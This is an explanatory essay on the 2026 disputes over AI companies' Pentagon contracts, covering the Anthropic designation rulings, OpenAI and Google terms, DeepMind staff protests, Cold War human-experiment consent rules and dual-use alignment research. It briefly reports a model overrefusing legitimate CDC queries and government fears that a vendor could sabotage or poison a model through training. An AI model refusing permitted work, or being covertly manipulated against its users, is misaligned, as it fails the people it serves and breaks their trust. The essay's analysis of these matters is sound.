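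Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Hegseth signed a formal designation on March 3. NNSA told its teams to pause NNSA-funded work that used Anthropic's AI, and issued stop-work orders to the company. It is unclear whether the orders covered the nuclear classifier. Even if they didn't, a researcher could lose a joint safety project because of an unrelated dispute.

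### The case for government control

The Pentagon's central argument is that Anthropic lacks the president's electoral mandate. Hegseth wrote that the commander in chief and the American people would determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Congress and the courts already decide what the military may do. If each supplier added its own rules, a commander's options would depend on which company had built the software, and a firm with very different politics from Anthropic's could claim the same power.

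Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their limits. An officer defending a base against a drone swarm can't wait for a company to answer the phone. Michael was also alarmed that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes that media reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use.

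Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He claimed only the right to decide what Anthropic would sell, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. His argument on autonomous weapons resembles a manufacturer's warning that a product isn't fit for a particular purpose, which is the kind of judgment safety researchers are competent to make. Their testing gives them less authority on surveillance, where Amodei's main complaint was that the law is out of date, and the Pentagon can fairly reply that Congress should fix it.

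But the Pentagon's argument depends on the law setting a real limit, and in secret work the government's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful. The Justice Department's 2002 memos on torture show how far those lawyers can stretch the meaning of "lawful". An elected government's right to choose its suppliers also doesn't settle what it may do to a supplier that refuses, which is the question Anthropic took to court.

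### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. One, from 2010, lets the secretary exclude a supplier if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the federal appeals court in Washington can review a designation made under it.

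In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. The government had first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off mid-operation. It dropped this argument after evidence that the company can't reach a model once the Pentagon is running it, and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin found no basis for expecting sabotage from a company that had argued openly over a contract. She concluded that the government was violating the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She also held that Hegseth had no power to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

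The Washington court had already refused in April to suspend the other designation while the case continued. It was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", a phrase quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 a panel upheld that designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

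The judges also disagreed about the government's reasons. The Washington majority thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Hegseth's ultimatum supports this, since he made the penalty depend on that term. For the opposing view, Lin could point to Michael's memo justifying the designation, which complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also noted that Michael emailed Amodei the day after the designation, "I think we are very close here." The government would hardly have kept negotiating for the product if it had seriously feared sabotage.

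The most important part of the Washington ruling for alignment researchers concerns model training. Anthropic pointed out that it has no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon will need new versions. On this reading, an alignment team that openly trains a model to refuse certain military tasks could make its employer a supply chain risk. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought "manipulate" meant deliberate subversion and deceit, and warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

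Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case on October 13. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it. Until a court rules otherwise, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, while Lin's ruling stops other agencies from carrying out Trump's ban.

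### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline. It published some of the wording in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and added to it on March 2 after a public outcry. Under the agreement, the Pentagon may use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", but the models may not direct autonomous weapons on their own where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

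Under that condition, the clause allows a weapon to act alone wherever the rules do. The main Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but doesn't require a person to approve every strike. The Pentagon can also rewrite its own directive. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies in force when it signed, but in the published wording only the directive is cited with a date, which might mean that later changes to it don't apply.

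The surveillance clause added in March is stronger. It says the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons", and it covers personal data bought from commercial brokers. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites legal experts who say government agencies can legally buy such data and have an AI model assemble it into profiles of individual Americans. The clause therefore prohibits something that "any lawful use" would otherwise permit. However, it does not cover accidental surveillance, and the phrase "consistent with applicable laws" is open to dispute. Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement.

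Google signed on April 27. In 2018 it had responded to staff protests over a military drone project by pledging not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed that pledge from its published AI principles in February 2025, citing global competition. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, the AI researcher Alex Turner recalls Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, insisting that the principles "haven't changed".

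Reports differ on whether Google's Pentagon contract restricts use for autonomous weapons and surveillance. An AI-generated summary on the OECD's monitoring site, *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), describes a contract without such restrictions. Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* quotes a clause under which Google's system "should not be used" for autonomous weapons, or for mass surveillance inside the United States, unless people suitably oversee and control it. Google hasn't confirmed the specific terms, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*.

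If Transformer's quotation is accurate, the limits in the contract aren't binding. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI pointed out, in a post on X that Transformer quotes, that "should not" creates no enforceable obligation, unlike "shall not". The contract reportedly gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful government operations. It also requires the company to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, according to 9to5Google. Bullock thinks Google would have to remove a safeguard that blocked a lawful use. He found OpenAI's terms firmer, but noted that OpenAI had published less of its contract and that other parts might weaken its promises.

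| | Anthropic's rules before the dispute | OpenAI's published terms | Google's reported terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Prohibited for lethal warfare | Prohibited where existing rules require human control | "Should not be used" without appropriate human oversight |
| Surveillance of Americans | Prohibited on a mass scale | Prohibited if intentional | "Should not be used" on a mass scale without appropriate human oversight |
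| Who controls the safeguards | Monitoring records risks but can't intervene | OpenAI | Google, which must adjust them on request |

In February, Google dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice controls for swarms of autonomous drones. It publicly cited a lack of resources, but records that Bloomberg reviewed showed that the decision followed an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web. Google was apparently willing to supply a general-purpose model but not to build a system for one particular weapon. Its researchers are therefore spared from designing drone swarms, but they may still not know whether an officer is using their model to choose targets.

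On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, for AI on classified networks, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports.

### What the safety staff can see

On its public service, Anthropic can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes stop it. The version of Claude for national security users records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic sees neither the scores nor the prompts, and it can't change the model or shut it down from outside. This helped the company show in court that it couldn't sabotage an operation. It also meant that Anthropic's staff couldn't tell whether the Pentagon was keeping to the two limits they had fought for, which Lin described as "purely contractual".

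Google's staff are in a similar position. The classified networks aren't connected to the public internet, and The Next Web reports that Google can't see what users ask its model there, how it answers or what decisions follow.

OpenAI claims to see more because it provides its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety filters and can update them. It also promises to keep safety and alignment researchers with security clearances "in the loop", though it doesn't explain how much they will see or whether they can stop anything. OpenAI argues that autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon, which its contract doesn't allow. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that current language models are too large and slow for something like a drone. But a model in a distant data center could still recommend targets.

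Safety staff also have to decide which refusals to keep. The Pentagon wanted an OpenAI tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to contract records described by Biddle (2026) in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. The request is partly reasonable. In 2025 the public version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose staff have good reasons to ask about dangerous germs, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. A model that won't discuss explosives would cause similar problems for a bomb disposal team. But a researcher who can't see how officers use the model has to guess which refusals get in their way and which prevent harm.

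An OpenAI researcher with a security clearance might be able to find out whether the Pentagon is keeping to the agreement. If she saw the Pentagon break it, she could tell managers who also had clearances, and OpenAI says it could then end the contract. Those managers would have to decide whether to end it knowing what the Pentagon did to Anthropic.

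## What happened when AI researchers objected to military contracts?

In 2018, protests by Google employees led the company to leave a military AI project. In 2026, employees tried and failed to stop a much broader Pentagon contract, although by then several of Google's most senior scientists had publicly promised never to support autonomous weapons.

### Project Maven and the 2018 pledge

Project Maven was a Pentagon program that used AI to identify objects in drone video. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's involvement and at least 12 resigned, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. In response, Google promised to stay out of weapons work and let its contract, worth a few million dollars, expire in March 2019. The data company Palantir took over the project, and Maven is now a core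 military system.

That same year, more than 5,000 people signed a pledge not to help anyone build, sell or use lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human intervention. Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, signed as an organization. Its head, Demis Hassabis, signed individually, as did Jeff Dean, one of the best-known engineers at Google and later its chief scientist. Nobody could enforce the pledge, but the names were public, so a colleague could ask a signer to keep it.

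Meanwhile, Google was rebuilding its ties with the Pentagon. In December 2022 it won a share of a $9 billion military cloud contract. By March 2026, a year after it dropped its promise about weapons, it was supplying agents based on Gemini, its main AI model, to the Pentagon's workforce of three million for unclassified tasks.

### Alex Turner's plan

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, spent the first months of 2026 trying to stop Google from going further, and later published an account, with dates, of whom he approached and what happened. Turner quotes private remarks only with permission and warns readers that they can't verify his descriptions of private conversations. A court filing, press reports and his recording of a conference session support part of his account.

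He began with a different issue. In January, Department of Homeland Security officers killed at least two people, and Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved. He wrote to Dean, who had publicly criticized the immigration raids. Dean suggested that he email Hassabis, Google chief executive Sundar Pichai, and the head of Google's cloud business. Turner emailed them on February 9, but none replied.

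Turner had already decided against a mass protest. He thought Google could easily lose a hundred ordinary engineers but not ten of its stars, and that Dean, who helped lead the Gemini project, might be enough on his own. He also thought the company could easily break up a large group by offering a few members big bonuses to stay, because the others would then stop trusting one another to quit.

### The poll that didn't take place

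On February 25, two days before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic to accept "any lawful use" terms, Turner was in Paris at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). The nonprofit was founded in 2024 to be "a unified voice" for its field and is one of the closest things AI safety has to a professional body. Stuart Russell, who chairs its steering committee, co-wrote the standard AI textbook and has campaigned against autonomous weapons for over a decade. Turner had worked in his lab.

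By Turner's account, he interrupted Russell at lunch and asked for a public statement. Russell agreed to call a vote of the association's members and to approach Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most honored scientists in AI. Turner had also asked Bengio directly, and Bengio's office soon replied that he would not make a statement, without giving a reason.

At the closing session, which Turner recorded, Russell called the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic an "extortion racket". He said the law should protect a company's right to refuse a sale, but that it was up to Google and OpenAI whether to take the same stand. He thought the association would try to poll its members online if there was time. Its interim executive director, Mark Nitzberg, said, "We will be asking the opinions of members," and directed everyone else to the membership desk. Nearly everyone in the room raised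 a hand in favor of a statement, and Turner paid $75 to join so he could vote.

Turner says Nitzberg texted him that the poll would close on Thursday night, and that Russell would sign a statement for the association if it had two-thirds support, or a personal one if it didn't.

No poll went out. On Thursday Nitzberg told Turner that the association would have to act after the deadline, and by Friday Turner understood that neither the association nor Russell would make a statement. He says the reasons kept changing, from a lack of time at first to the argument that Anthropic had already refused in public and so no longer needed support.

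Two days was very little time for a young organization to poll its members, and Russell had been careful on stage to promise nothing definite. But lack of time was no longer an excuse after Friday, since Anthropic was in court for months and Google didn't sign its own agreement until late April. Turner asked Nitzberg for private introductions to Google's decision-makers, which would have taken the association little effort, and says a message he sent on March 30 went unanswered. Nitzberg did refund Turner's $75. Turner is the only source for why the poll was canceled, and Russell and Nitzberg may remember the reasons differently.

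Even if the poll had succeeded, the resulting statement would have been narrower than the one the anthropologists' association issued on the Human Terrain System. The association judged the work itself, while Russell proposed only to defend a company's right to turn the work down. That would have given a researcher at Google no guidance about her own job.

Computing also has older professional bodies, such as the Association for Computing Machinery, which has a code of ethics. Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) note in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* that many critics think such codes are too abstract to affect what people do. Outside these bodies, prominent scientists including Russell, Bengio, Hinton and Nitzberg signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025. It proposed an international agreement to prohibit some uses of AI, and gave autonomous weapons and mass surveillance as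 examples. Turner complains that these scientists supported the general principle and then kept quiet when a particular government was on the other side.

### Letters, a resignation and a legal brief

On February 26 Turner posted a message on an internal DeepMind channel urging the industry to "stand strong with Anthropic". More than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart, and he wrote to them privately to find signers for a petition to Dean. About 250 people signed within a day or two. They asked Dean to do everything he could to stop any deal that allowed autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Turner later regretted that, like Anthropic, he had asked to protect only Americans from surveillance.

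Other letters circulated that month. About 800 Google employees and 100 from OpenAI signed one supporting Anthropic's position, and more than 100 people at DeepMind demanded that nobody use its research or models for weapons development or autonomous targeting.

After OpenAI signed with the Pentagon, some customers boycotted ChatGPT, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic", and within days the company added the clause on domestic surveillance. So protest did change one military contract in 2026. OpenAI had announced its deal and published some of the wording while the public was still paying attention, which gave its critics an advantage that Google's would lack.

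When Anthropic sued in March, a nonprofit called Protect Democracy organized a court brief from AI professionals at competing companies, who wrote that Anthropic's technical and policy concerns were legitimate. Eighteen of the signers came from DeepMind, and Turner says he recruited eight of them. He also approached Dean, a senior Google executive, who signed even though Google itself stayed out of the case.

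The New York Times reported on March 18, in a passage that Turner reproduces, that the brief had added to some officials' doubts about relying on Google. The company had already walked away from one military contract after a staff protest, and the officials worried it might do so again. This made the government hesitate for a while, which the signers may not have expected, but there is no sign that the signatures changed the minds of Google's leaders.

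### Lunch with Dean and a message to Hassabis

Throughout March, Turner says, senior managers assured him that Google's leaders shared his concerns and would never accept "any lawful use" terms. He didn't believe them, and wrote a memo citing Google's other government contracts, the antitrust cases against it and the weakening of its AI principles. As far as he could tell, the memo persuaded none of the managers.

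On March 17 Turner had lunch with Dean at Google's headquarters in California. Turner believed that the 2018 pledge already obliged Dean to quit if Google signed, and he hoped Dean would say so to Pichai. Several other senior employees had told Turner they would back Dean if he did. Turner also brought a draft oversight framework, under which Dean would head a review body for military contracts. Dean didn't take up that idea, and Turner won't say what else they discussed.

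On April 1 he sent the framework to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They didn't answer his first message. After a reminder, one of them referred him to more junior colleagues, who liked the framework but told him he wouldn't hear back for months. He went back to the senior staff and offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer their questions, but got no reply.

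Turner concludes from the final contract that Dean probably never threatened to leave, because otherwise Google would have won at least one binding limit. That guess is not very secure. Pichai might have preferred losing Dean to provoking the Pentagon, and Turner himself thinks the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, although he argues that Google could then have walked away.

### Six hundred signatures

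On April 27 more than 580 employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified military work. "As people working on AI, we know that these systems can centralize power," they wrote (quoted in Bloomberg, *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work*, 2026). They argued that Google could neither see nor stop a harmful use on a classified network. More than 20 of the signers were directors or vice presidents. A third of them asked to stay anonymous for fear of retaliation. Turner signed too, though he thought a ban on all classified contracts was the wrong limit.

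Google signed its agreement with the Pentagon within hours, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. By then the letter had more than 600 signatures, and one DeepMind researcher later put the number at about a thousand. Google and the Pentagon had been negotiating since at least March, so the signers, like James Franck in June 1945, were probably trying to reverse a decision that others had already made.

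Turner heard the news from a group chat at 11:45 that night. He says Google never announced the deal to its staff, and the researcher who estimated the signatures told Beatrice Nolan of Fortune much the same. Google did send employees a memo saying it "proudly" works with the American military.

A week later, DeepMind staff in London asked Google to recognize two unions. The Communication Workers Union said that 98 percent of its members at DeepMind had voted for the move (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Google replied that its workforce had held no vote, which was true, since only existing union members had taken part. Recognition would cover about 1,000 people. The staff wanted Google to restore its old promise on weapons and surveillance and create an independent ethics body. They also wanted each employee to have the right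 to refuse a project on moral grounds, which would let a researcher turn down military work without having to show that her profession forbids it.

### The people who left

Turner left on June 9. He had no other job and had turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team. When he wrote his essay, he knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security at Google. Mayrhofer wrote that he would not take part in "proactively harming people". eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’* reports that he also accused Google of quietly giving up its climate goals and of making such decisions without internal debate.

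Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, said in April that the deal made him "incredibly ashamed", but he stayed until October. He then told the BBC that Google's oversight was too weak for military and classified work and for the safe development of superintelligence.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on AI for electrical grids, left on October 20. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal became public, using up her sick leave and vacation. She also objected to Google's cloud contract with Israel. In a letter to colleagues, she wrote that racing to deploy AI agents in today's society "will definitely be a net evil".

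In a BBC interview, Liguori said her contract in principle barred her from criticizing Google for the rest of her life, according to a Chinese report (王, 2026, *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*). She spoke anyway, reasoning that stating facts isn't criticism. She also described colleagues who kept quiet because they feared for their careers. These pressures limited what a departing researcher could safely say much as state secrecy would, though no state secret was involved.

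Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its policies and AI principles, gives staff safe channels for raising concerns, and has strict rules against retaliation. EconoTimes notes that the BBC reported further departures without giving a total. The four who explained themselves publicly didn't all want the same thing. A contract with firm limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance might have kept Turner, but it probably wouldn't have satisfied Liguori.

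The two executives whom Turner had lobbied hardest also gave up their jobs, though neither man's move is good evidence of a protest. Hassabis stepped aside as DeepMind's chief executive on August 5 (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026), and Dean left Google at about the same time. Turner praised Dean for honoring his pledge but acknowledged that no public information tied Dean's departure to the Pentagon. *The messy politics behind Google’s big AI shakeup* mentions "internal ethical conflicts" as a possible factor in that month's changes, along with pressure to release products faster. The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* suggests that Hassabis stepped aside because he reportedly found management unfulfilling.

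Hassabis had defended Google's decision to drop its weapons promise in 2025. He told an interviewer that the world had become much more dangerous and that nobody could assume any longer that democratic values would win. He said the company's real principle had always been that a project's benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Turner objects that a principle has to rule something out in advance, and that Google can't weigh the harms of uses it will never hear about.

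Hassabis also told his biographer that he had given up on formal safeguards at Google and chosen to build trust, so that he would be "at the table" when a safety question came up. Turner responds in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that Hassabis was at the table for this contract, and it contains no binding limits. That is strong evidence about this decision, but it can't show what Hassabis may have prevented on other occasions.

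### Why did protest work in 2018 and not in 2026?

Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned from Google over Maven, blames the labor market. She told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting have weakened tech workers, and that companies now hope AI will replace some of them. This probably explains why many engineers stayed quiet. It is a weaker explanation for leading AI researchers, whom rival companies were still eager to hire.

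She also thinks Google learned from 2018. It shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, so employees have fewer ways to find one another. Signatures fell from about 4,000 in 2018 to at most 1,000 in April 2026, which is consistent with her view. Some employees had never heard of the 2026 letter.

The government was also more threatening. Google could drop Maven in 2018 without expecting punishment, but in 2026 it had just seen the Pentagon declare Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hegseth's January memo also gave the Pentagon 180 days to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts, a deadline that Turner calculated as July 8. Google had good reason to be afraid, but it had bid for military cloud work in 2022 and dropped its weapons promise in 2025, well before anyone threatened Anthropic. Fear may better explain why Google accepted such weak limits than why it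 wanted the business.

Google had rivals willing to take the work in both years, so their presence doesn't clearly distinguish the two. OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to similar terms, so Google's refusal would not have kept AI off classified networks. Palantir had been just as ready to replace Google on Maven. The rivals did make it easier for Google's managers to present the deal as normal. Turner thinks Google, OpenAI and Anthropic might have held out together if Google had shown some independence earlier, but each company negotiated alone.

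Money mattered too, though it didn't always decide the outcome. Maven was worth a few million dollars, while the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group alone for 2027. But Turner points out that Google's new principles also led it to abandon a bid for a $10 billion contract in 2018.

The protesters' target had also changed. Maven was a single project with an end date, and Google could satisfy its staff by not renewing the contract. In 2026 the protesters were objecting to the military use of a general-purpose model that most of the company was helping to build. Google's withdrawal from the drone-swarm contest suggests that it could still turn down work on a particular weapon.

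The government's threats and the change of target seem to explain the most, because both made refusal much more damaging to a company than letting a small contract lapse. Closed mailing lists and a weaker job market then made it harder for employees to impose consequences on a company that said yes.

### What do students and AI companies think of military work?

The people who sign letters may not be typical of their field. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed business decision-makers at AI companies and found that they saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer and its contracting rules as the main obstacle. Bowne was serving in the US military, and he asked people who sell AI, who may well think differently from the researchers who build it. His study also predates the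 contracts disputed in 2026.

Abdalla and colleagues asked computer science students in Canada and the United States about their job searches. Among 90 who were in their final year or had just graduated, 48 percent had no concern about the military using their work, and 30 percent were concerned or strongly concerned. Men were about twice as likely as other respondents to be unconcerned. When students ranked six factors that mattered in a job, they put pay first on average and ethical concerns last. The sample is small, and the researchers warn that it doesn't represent computer science students in general.

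The students' comments help explain the numbers. Some said they would be proud to serve their country. Several said their decision would depend on the project, and that selling cloud storage to the military was different from building weapons. Others argued that if they turned a job down, someone else would take it, which is the argument Williams's pacifist chemist heard from his senior colleague.

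The students also underestimated how many people in their field were concerned about military use. They guessed 17 percent, a little over half the actual share. A young researcher who makes the same mistake at work will expect to be almost alone if she objects.

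## Which of the old problems carry over to alignment research?

The researchers who left Google in 2026 objected to weapons, surveillance and weak oversight. They hardly mentioned informed consent, which was one of the anthropologists' main concerns about the Human Terrain System. This is understandable, since an alignment researcher may go years without interviewing or experimenting on anyone. But the Pentagon's consent rules grew out of weapons research, and soldiers who use military AI can end up in much the same position as the soldiers those rules failed to protect.

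### A secret rule about consent

In August 1947, American judges at Nuremberg sentenced seven people to death for atrocities committed in the name of medical research. Their ruling set out ten rules for experiments on human beings, which became known as the Nuremberg Code. The first rule makes subjects' voluntary consent "absolutely essential". Subjects must be free from force and deceit, and must understand the purpose and hazards of the experiment. Each researcher has a personal duty to ensure this and can't delegate it.

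The American military soon faced the question itself, when the air force wanted a nuclear-powered aircraft but did not know how much radiation a crew could stand. In 1949 the project's medical advisers recommended experiments on volunteers, and in 1950 an army general proposed using 200 service members. An advisory board of the Atomic Energy Commission concluded that such experiments were not justified. The Department of Defense's *Report on Search for Human Radiation Experiment Records* (1997) says the air force instead paid researchers to observe cancer patients in Houston who were having radiation treatment, and to measure how the radiation affected their coordination.

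By 1952, fear of Soviet chemical and biological weapons had revived the debate. Stephen Jackson, a Pentagon lawyer, proposed adopting the Nuremberg Code, and Anna Rosenberg, an assistant secretary of defense, asked for written, witnessed consent. Charles Wilson, the new Secretary of Defense, signed the policy on February 26, 1953. The Wilson memorandum was in some ways stricter than the Nuremberg Code, because it required the written consent Rosenberg wanted and the head of the army, navy or air force had to approve each experiment.

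But the memorandum was Top Secret, and it covered only research on atomic, biological and chemical warfare. Wilson sent it to the heads of the three services and copied two other bodies. The next day an official asked to reproduce it for five committees that dealt directly with human experiments, and Wilson's office refused. A soldier in an experiment had no way of knowing that the rule existed. The Pentagon did not declassify the memorandum until August 1975.

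The army did pass the policy on to some of its researchers within a few months. Even so, two army investigators, James Taylor and William Johnson, concluded in 1975 that secrecy had made it easy to remain ignorant of the rules or to disregard them outright. The Institute of Medicine's *Veterans at Risk* (1993) summarizes their report. The army had never spelled out which experiments needed approval. In 1953 it did not seek approval for Operation TOP HAT in Alabama, in which soldiers tested ways of cleaning off mustard gas, nerve gas and biological agents. The army called the test a "local field exercise" and part of the soldiers' "line of duty". The soldiers had not volunteered, and nobody told them what they were taking part in.

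Approvals became looser still. In 1957 researchers tested stronger nerve agents without seeking new approval, on the grounds that they were only extending old projects. In 1959 the Secretary of the Army approved in advance every project that used "non-lethal incapacitating agents".

### Volunteers for something else

Much of this work took place at Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland. According to Health.mil's *Edgewood Arsenal Chemical Agent Exposure Studies* (2015), about 7,000 volunteers took part between 1955 and 1975. Researchers gave some of them nerve agents, antidotes or hallucinogens, and gave others placebos. A later three-volume study detected no significant long-term health effects. But the army had sworn the volunteers to secrecy, and some were still waiting for follow-up care decades later, according to the American Homefront Project's *Decades After Secret Chemical Tests, Veterans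 Await Notification and Medical Care* (2018).

Some of these people had volunteered for something else. In February 1958, Master Sergeant James Stanley signed up for what the army presented as a test of protective clothing, according to the Supreme Court's *United States v. Stanley* (1987). Oyez, an online archive of Supreme Court cases, recounts that researchers secretly gave him LSD during his month at the army's chemical warfare laboratories. The Court ruled that he could not sue for damages because his injuries arose from his military service. Four justices dissented, and the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *ACHRE Report* notes that the dissents invoked the Nuremberg Code.

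Health.mil's *Cold War* describes field tests of LSD at two army bases in 1958 and 1960, and says that everyone involved was a volunteer. Stanley's case shows why calling people volunteers is not much reassurance by itself. The same page says that probably nobody will ever know how many veterans the tests of this period exposed.

The army suspended all its research on volunteers in 1975. The radiation committee, which President Clinton appointed in 1994, identified nearly 4,000 experiments that the government had sponsored between 1944 and 1974. Most used small amounts of radioactive material to trace processes in the body, and probably did no physical harm. In the most notorious experiments, researchers injected plutonium into hospital patients without their knowledge, to learn about the dangers to people who built atomic bombs.

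The committee's *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report* concludes that officials understood early on that research needed consent, but finds little evidence that anyone sought it except from healthy subjects. Doctors commonly used patients without telling them. The committee wanted to ban waivers of consent in secret research and have independent outsiders with security clearances review such work. According to the Department of Energy, Clinton told agencies to propose rules that would end the waivers and require that subjects be told which agency is the sponsor and that permanent records be kept.

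### Whom do today's rules protect?

The Common Rule, the main federal regulation on human research, can cover the Pentagon and the CIA, among other agencies (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019). It defines a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains information, by dealing with the person or by using private data that identify them. Federal law also generally forbids the Pentagon to pay for experiments on people without their informed consent, and the 2020 edition of the Pentagon's own instruction on human subjects guards against officers pressing their troops to take part.

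But the Common Rule applies only to research. Its list of activities that do not count as research, as quoted by Karmanos, a cancer center in Detroit, includes "authorized operational activities (as determined by each agency)" in support of defense and intelligence. The army reasoned similarly about TOP HAT. The modern exclusion is at least public, but it still lets the agency decide which of its activities count as research.

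Suppose the army asks sixty soldiers to sort recorded images of vehicles, with and without the software that makes mistakes in dust. The soldiers are clearly research subjects, so an ethics board would review the study and the soldiers could refuse to take part. The rules work well here, although the study is unlikely to harm anyone.

The next month a brigade takes the software on patrol, logs its mistakes and sends the logs to the developer. The soldiers now face much more danger, but the army can call the patrol an operation, so they can't decline. They couldn't refuse a new rifle either, and no army could function if every soldier had to consent to his equipment. Still, the developer is learning from the risks they take, and may find out from the logs, before the soldiers do, that the software fails in dust.

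The radiation committee examined a similar case, in which the government studied uranium miners in the American West who were digging material for its weapons. The miners were breathing far more radon than scientists considered safe, but the government didn't have the mines ventilated or warn the men properly. At least several hundred died of lung cancer. The government wronged these men gravely even though it wasn't experimenting on them. Although soldiers on patrol can't expect a right to refuse the software, they can fairly expect the army to tell them about any faults it knows of.

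The software may also have been trained on video of a town whose residents have never heard of the software. If a researcher uses private records that identify those residents, the rules may cover them, though a review board can waive the consent requirement in some cases. The rules don't apply when an intelligence officer searches the same records for a suspect. A researcher on a compartmented project might not know whether her work is for research or for a search like that. Asking everyone in the video for permission would be impractical and would warn any smuggler among them. A board could still ask whether the project needs the faces of the other residents.

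The driver whom the software marks as hostile is in the greatest danger, but the consent rules protect him only if he is also a research subject. Consent is the wrong protection anyway, because armies don't ask their enemies for permission to attack. A civilian driver needs the soldiers to check before they fire and the army to investigate if they make a mistake, and the laws of war deal with both. Unlike an Afghan villager, who could at least see the social scientist who came with a patrol to question him, the driver may never know that software was involved.

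### Harm without a victim

Peacock and colleagues began their ethical advice to anthropologists with the duty not to harm the people they study. An ethnographer who learns that an elder controls a village's water can follow this rule, because she knows who might suffer if a commander misuses her report and can leave the elder out.

A researcher who finds a training method that makes any AI model follow its instructions more reliably can't protect people by removing their names, as an anthropologist who studied a village might. A hospital can use the method to keep a model from inventing test results, and a police state can use it to keep a model from refusing to draw up lists of dissidents. If she publishes the method, both can use it without hiring her.

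How much this matters depends on what "alignment" means. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research group, limits the term to the pursuit of intended objectives. Under that definition, a model that faithfully carries out a cruel order is aligned. The paper notes that other writers also include the ethics of a system's effects on society. The Pentagon's AI office defines alignment by how well a model represents "human preferences or values", which leaves open whose values count.

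The narrow kind of alignment can still save lives. The paper describes how a timing error in a Patriot missile battery let through an Iraqi Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in 1991, and how Patriots shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, killing three people. These were failures of conventional software, but an AI system that pursued the wrong objective could kill people in the same way, and people should want to prevent that whether or not they support the war.

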